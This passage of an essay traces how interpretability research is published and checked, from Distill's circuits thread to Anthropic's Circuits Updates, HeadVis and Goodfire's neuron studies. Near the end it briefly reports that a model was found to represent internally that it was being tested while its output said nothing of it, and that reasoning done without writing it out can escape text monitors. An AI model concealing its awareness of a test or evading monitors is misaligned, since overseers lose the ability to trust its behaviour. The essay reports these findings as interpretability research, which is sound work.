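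Tasks are unlikely to give anyone the idea that a network contains curve detectors. But once someone has made a specific claim about a neuron, the DeepMind team's approach seems safer, because experienced researchers can look at the same picture for years and agree on the wrong interpretation. According to one such researcher, this happened with the neuron for cats and cars.

### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

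Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In*, now works at the AI company Goodfire. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread the best-known examples of tangled neurons. Those examples had helped persuade the field to accept superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into the same ones. Many researchers had therefore stopped studying neurons directly and first trained a second network to untangle them.

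Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Gao Yunyi's *Overturning Everything* (2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. Because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, generating images only for the highest activation tends to add whiskers and fur. The team adjusted the constraints so that the generated images activated the network more like real photographs do. They also looked at what lowered the neuron's activation. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat raised it, while balls, wheels and round faces lowered it.

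That is the kind of shared feature that *Zoom In* had ruled out. The new reading covers more cases than the old one, although cat legs fit it less obviously than cat faces do. It is still partly an interpretation of pictures. The artificial-curve test from 2020 would be a good way to check it. If the new reading is right, a plain drawn V, with no cat or car, should activate the neuron, and a circle should not.

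The other example was a circuit in which information about cars seemed to pass into a group of dog neurons. Gao reports that the generated images showed dogs because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars. Cammarata's team traced the connections, switched some of them off, and concluded that the neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which can be cars or dogs.

Besides weak tools, Cammarata blames the design of InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that he and his colleagues could easily interpret. In a model with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons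 interpretable in an older model. Both the models and the tools had changed, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from better tools.

One language-model example isolates a fault in a tool. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions. The tool examined only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata is wary of his own percentages, and says he kept a rough score because early reviewers felt lost without one.

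Other researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

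Two studies in November 2026 checked descriptions of neurons in ways that don't depend on how convincing the descriptions look. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron helped the model produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. Judged by the inputs alone, these would have looked like two unrelated subjects, and an automated description based on what activated the neuron did not mention John.

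*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tests descriptions that AI agents wrote for each neuron. Another model, given only the description, could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely related to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

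In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the outside group inneratom-ai (2026) found one reason neurons might look tidier than they are. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai sorted the text with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent order in those models therefore came from the sorting, just as the detail in a saliency map comes from the input image. The group has not yet run this check on the Goodfire model and thinks the result could differ there.

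It also counted how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, no person could look at them all.

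## The Transformer Circuits Thread and its informal updates

Distill published the work on curve detectors in an experimental format called a "thread", a series of linked articles on one question that the journal could keep adding to. The thread on circuits opened in March 2020 with an article by Olah and colleagues. Anthropic later adopted the format on its own website, where its interpretability team publishes everything from long papers to notes of a few paragraphs.

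### What a thread allows

A machine learning paper normally has to stand alone and be of general interest, but research on circuits tends to produce smaller results, such as an account of one family of neurons. Distill suggested that the natural unit for this work was a short article. A thread makes such articles practical because each can build on the ones before it. *Zoom In* argued that circuits were worth studying, and another article catalogued the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, so later authors could go straight to narrower topics such as curve detectors, which were to get three articles.

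Distill wanted threads to combine discussion with work at an earlier stage than its full papers. Anyone could suggest an article in a Slack channel, and newcomers could ask there for a small project. Authors already in a thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. The journal also invited comments from neighbouring fields. Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill* mentions two neuroscientists, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, who saw a "striking parallel" between how neurons sort themselves into a neural network's branches and the separate pathways of the brain's cortex. Distill called threads an experiment that might turn out to be terrible, and planned to try two before deciding.

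By December 2021 Distill was on hiatus. Anthropic's team explained on the home page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it would previously have submitted its work to Distill, but was instead following David Ha's example of building a website for a research project. The thread's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), moved from image classifiers to transformers, the networks behind most language models. It started with models of at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96.

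Alongside this paper, the team released material that would not normally count as publications. It posted exercises on how networks implement algorithms, videos of "very rough informal talks", and a description of Garcon, its software for examining large models. It also released PySvelte, which connects Python to interactive web diagrams. Newcomers could practise the reasoning and try some of the tools, which is close to what Olah and Carter had wanted in 2017.

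The move reduced outside oversight. Distill's thread was open to outsiders, and someone uninvolved could rule on a disputed article. Anthropic's home page mentions possible collaborations with other institutions, but no outsider can reject an article when a company publishes its own research.

The Thread's readers got web pages instead of PDFs. When the team published two long papers on tracing circuits in March 2025, the software developer Willison (2025) was delighted by their linkable sections and interactive diagrams and asked for more of the same.

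### Notes for a lab meeting

In May 2023 the team began to publish collections of small results. It introduced the first issue, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023), as a mix of developing ideas, some of which might become papers, and minor points that probably never would. In later issues, it also asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

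The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* shows how mixed these collections could be. Its nine items, most with named authors, include job openings, experiments, summaries of other groups' papers and an essay on caloric, the imaginary fluid that scientists once used to explain heat. In the essay, Tom Henighan argued that a wrong theory can still lead to useful results, and accepted that superposition might well be disproved. Cammarata attacked superposition two and a half years later.

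One item corrects a method the team had published in October 2023 for training the second network used in dictionary learning. At large sizes, that method often produced many features that never activated, or many that were nearly identical. Six months later the team published a better method with the exact settings, so other groups did not have to wait for a paper. The researchers admitted that they had not tested every change separately and had aimed only to lower the training loss, which was not their ultimate goal. A reviewer could reasonably have asked for those tests, and running them would have delayed the correction.

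In the same issue, Olah and three colleagues proposed a different training objective. They had tried it briefly on a one-layer model and found the features about as good as the usual ones. They did not consider this conclusive and suggested that others might investigate. Few researchers would write a paper about an idea that made no obvious difference, so without the notes, other people might have tried it without knowing about the earlier result.

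Olah's contribution to the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which Adam Jermyn edited, has no new experiment at all. Olah re-explains parts of the 2021 paper, which described attention heads. At each token, a head decides which tokens to take information from, and what to take. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token $i$ and another called a key for each available token $j$. Leaving out a scaling constant, it turns them into shares of attention:

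$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

The better a token's key matches the query, the larger that token's share of attention, and the shares add up to one. Researchers call this part of the head its QK circuit. The OV circuit determines what information the head reads from those tokens and writes to the current one.

In 2021 the team had no way to extract features from a model, so it looked for heads that copy tokens by examining the matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. Each entry measures how much attending to one token raises the model's score for outputting a given token. If a head copies perfectly, attending to a token raises only that token's score, so the matrix has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales certain vectors, are then all positive, so the team used positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying.

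Olah's note replaces this with a simpler description. A copying head turns a feature X, meaning that X is present, into say(X), which makes the model output X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X), a record that X came just before. An induction head, which continues repeated patterns, uses both. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", the head attends to the token marked prev(Mrs), which is "Dalloway", and copies it.

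The note is a research distillation of work by Olah's own team. It also addresses a complaint Olah and Jermyn had made a year earlier, that numbers may not track the property of interest, by explaining why the eigenvalues should track copying. But Olah's diagrams show what he expects the matrices to look like, and the note does not measure them.

By then the collections were shrinking. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's announcements, lists eight issues for 2024, including one in July with five topics. Most 2025 issues had one or two. The September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) has a single short, easy-to-follow note by Jermyn and Wes Gurnee, who had noticed that a text and its translation share more active features as they get longer. To check whether stray activations caused this, they compared first sentences with last ones, then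 did the same with unrelated sentences. They concluded that the model builds a richer understanding as it reads.

The May, June and October issues in 2026 also have one note each, but the June and October notes summarise projects written up in full elsewhere. The full post for the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is on the forum LessWrong, and an interactive demo is on another site. Updates used to hold results too small for a paper, but they can now be notices of longer write-ups. The team has also given some preliminary notes their own pages since 2024, so smaller issues do not necessarily mean less informal publishing.

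Nobody outside the team has to approve the informal updates. Many of the later notes name an editor, but the editors are colleagues. The request to read the notes as brief lab-meeting remarks appears only at the top of the issue. Each note has its own link, so readers who follow one from another paper land below this warning. A later author could easily cite preliminary evidence as an established finding. Formal publication does not prevent this either, since the ViviDoc paper overstated the evidence in one of Distill's own reviews. The speed seems worth the risk for small corrections and failed ideas. The risk is harder to justify for a surprising claim about a model's safety, because people will repeat it without the warning.

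### Looking inside an attention head

In May 2026 the team published *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an article built around a visual tool of the same name. Olah was not an author. The article examines attention heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool colours each token in a text by how strongly it attends to some other token. When the reader hovers over a token, the page shows which tokens it attends to.

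In one case, Luger and colleagues studied an induction head that works on rhyme. At the word "gleam" in a poem, the head attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. They broke the attention score down into pairs of features and found that the head was matching the "ee" sound. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

A harder case is a head they say they only partly understand. HeadVis lists the tokens that give and receive the most attention on average, and for this head both lists were mostly places, with some people and teams. The example texts were confusing. In one, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". In another, the basketball team name "Knicks" attended to the player Jason Kidd but "Nets" did not, although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

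That suggested the head might be avoiding things that belong together, so the researchers tested it on sentences of their own. "Madrid" attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. "Europe" attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list. They named the pattern same-set suppression.

They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, though one was not. For example, a sentence might read "Paris, Lyon, Rome, Nice and Lille are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, the foreign city received more attention from the country's name than any other city. Picking a city at random would identify the foreign one 20% of the time.

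The head's queries and keys explain how this happens. Luger and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Before the head processes them, a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average similarity of 0.17. The head reverses this, giving a country's query an average similarity of −0.47 to the keys of its own cities and 0.01 to those of cities elsewhere.

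Because the shares of attention add up to one, lowering the scores of four cities raises the fifth city's share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each French city scores −2 and Rome scores 0. Counting only the cities, Rome gets about 65% of the attention and each French city about 9%, even though nothing in the head raises Rome's score.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the 185 sentences all have the same form, and the researchers wrote them after guessing the mechanism. When they went back to ordinary text, some examples had nothing to do with places, and others had attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out. They concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does.

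They did make progress on the "Ivory" example. The text described a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. A different head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features onto "a", which the place head then picked up. The text alone would not have revealed this. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, which Luger and colleagues point out is well above the figure for Zambia. It is also far below 0.87, so a mismatch with Zambia explains only some of the attention from "Ivory".

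In another of their cases, the researchers tested years one by one and found that an early attention head attended strongly between the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", only for years up to 1986. This limit was not apparent from browsing the head's attention patterns and features, which both suggested that it connected the parts of all years from 1000 to 1999.

In both cases, visual inspection suggested the idea, and a systematic test showed how far it held. Readers can do much of the inspection themselves, but they cannot repeat the 185-sentence trial on the same head, because the public release of HeadVis has no working box for typing new sentences and Anthropic has not released Claude Haiku 3.5's weights.

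### Who took it up

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread is the clearest case of borrowing from Distill, since its home page credits Distill's Circuits thread as its inspiration. Ha's site had also used Distill's template.

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts HeadVis in collaboration with Anthropic. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June that the site's version covered more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Each head has its own link, and other websites can embed it. Users can rank the heads by measurements such as an induction score and look at the top few. That score counts only literal repetition, and Luger and colleagues warn that it does not track fuzzier heads like the one for rhyme.

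People outside the team have also built on its research. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that the group OpenMOSS extended Anthropic's circuit tracing to cover attention, and that Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the field through a course, drafted a replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts across six open models. Their use of Anthropic's methods and results does not show that they agreed with its views on exposition.

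Goodfire's essays are a less certain case. Cammarata published an illustrated "informal research essay" with an estimated reading time of 65 minutes, and Tigges and colleagues published their companion paper with an atlas of neurons that readers can explore. Both look a lot like Distill articles. Cammarata contributed to the Circuits thread and helped write Distill's farewell, so some influence is very likely, but a shared author and a similar look don't establish that Goodfire copied the format. The evidence is even weaker for Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* belongs to a series of progress updates that resembles Circuits Updates, but any research team might post its progress.

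Making such tools has become much easier. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it often takes only a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt. The code release for Anthropic's *headvis* leaves the model-specific parts unfinished and includes instructions for users to have Claude write them. This removes part of the effort that had discouraged authors from writing for Distill, though someone still has to decide what is worth showing.

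### More than people can look at

Although the pictures have become easier to make, there is now more to look at. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. It tests averaging the model's activity over each speaker's turn before extracting features. In a hypothetical turn of 500 tokens with 50 features active at each, this would leave 50 activations to read instead of 25,000. With a Claude model as judge, the averaged features gave the better overall description 77% of the time, but they identified the right turn among ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

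The usual displays can also mislead. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe two features that seem to be about the colour green. The texts that activate them look alike, and so do the words they promote. When the researchers inhibited one feature and asked the model for the colour of grass, its answer changed from green to red. The answer stayed the same when they inhibited the other, which turned out to concern the codes that programmers use for colours.

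Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the example texts alone. Adding the words that each feature promotes barely helped. When it also saw which later features each one affects, it scored 0.355, better but still poor. The researchers made the test hard by choosing features that look alike, but the result still suggests that someone who browses examples may learn what a feature responds to without learning what it does.

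Other researchers have begun to use sentences instead of pictures to explain activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but it is not directly rewarded for being true or easy to understand.

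The team used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. Such checks seem essential because fluent prose is even easier to believe than a picture of a dog's head, and readers can't tell from a sentence which parts the activation supports.

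Some of the reading is now automated too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for safety work, based partly on automated descriptions. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

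On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

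Lindsey also sees a growing need for "legible public communication" about why models misbehave, for instance when they attack real computer systems. Many readers of such explanations will not be researchers who want to explore a circuit. Judging by Sarma and Kay's experiment, a clear written account will probably help these readers more than an interactive figure.
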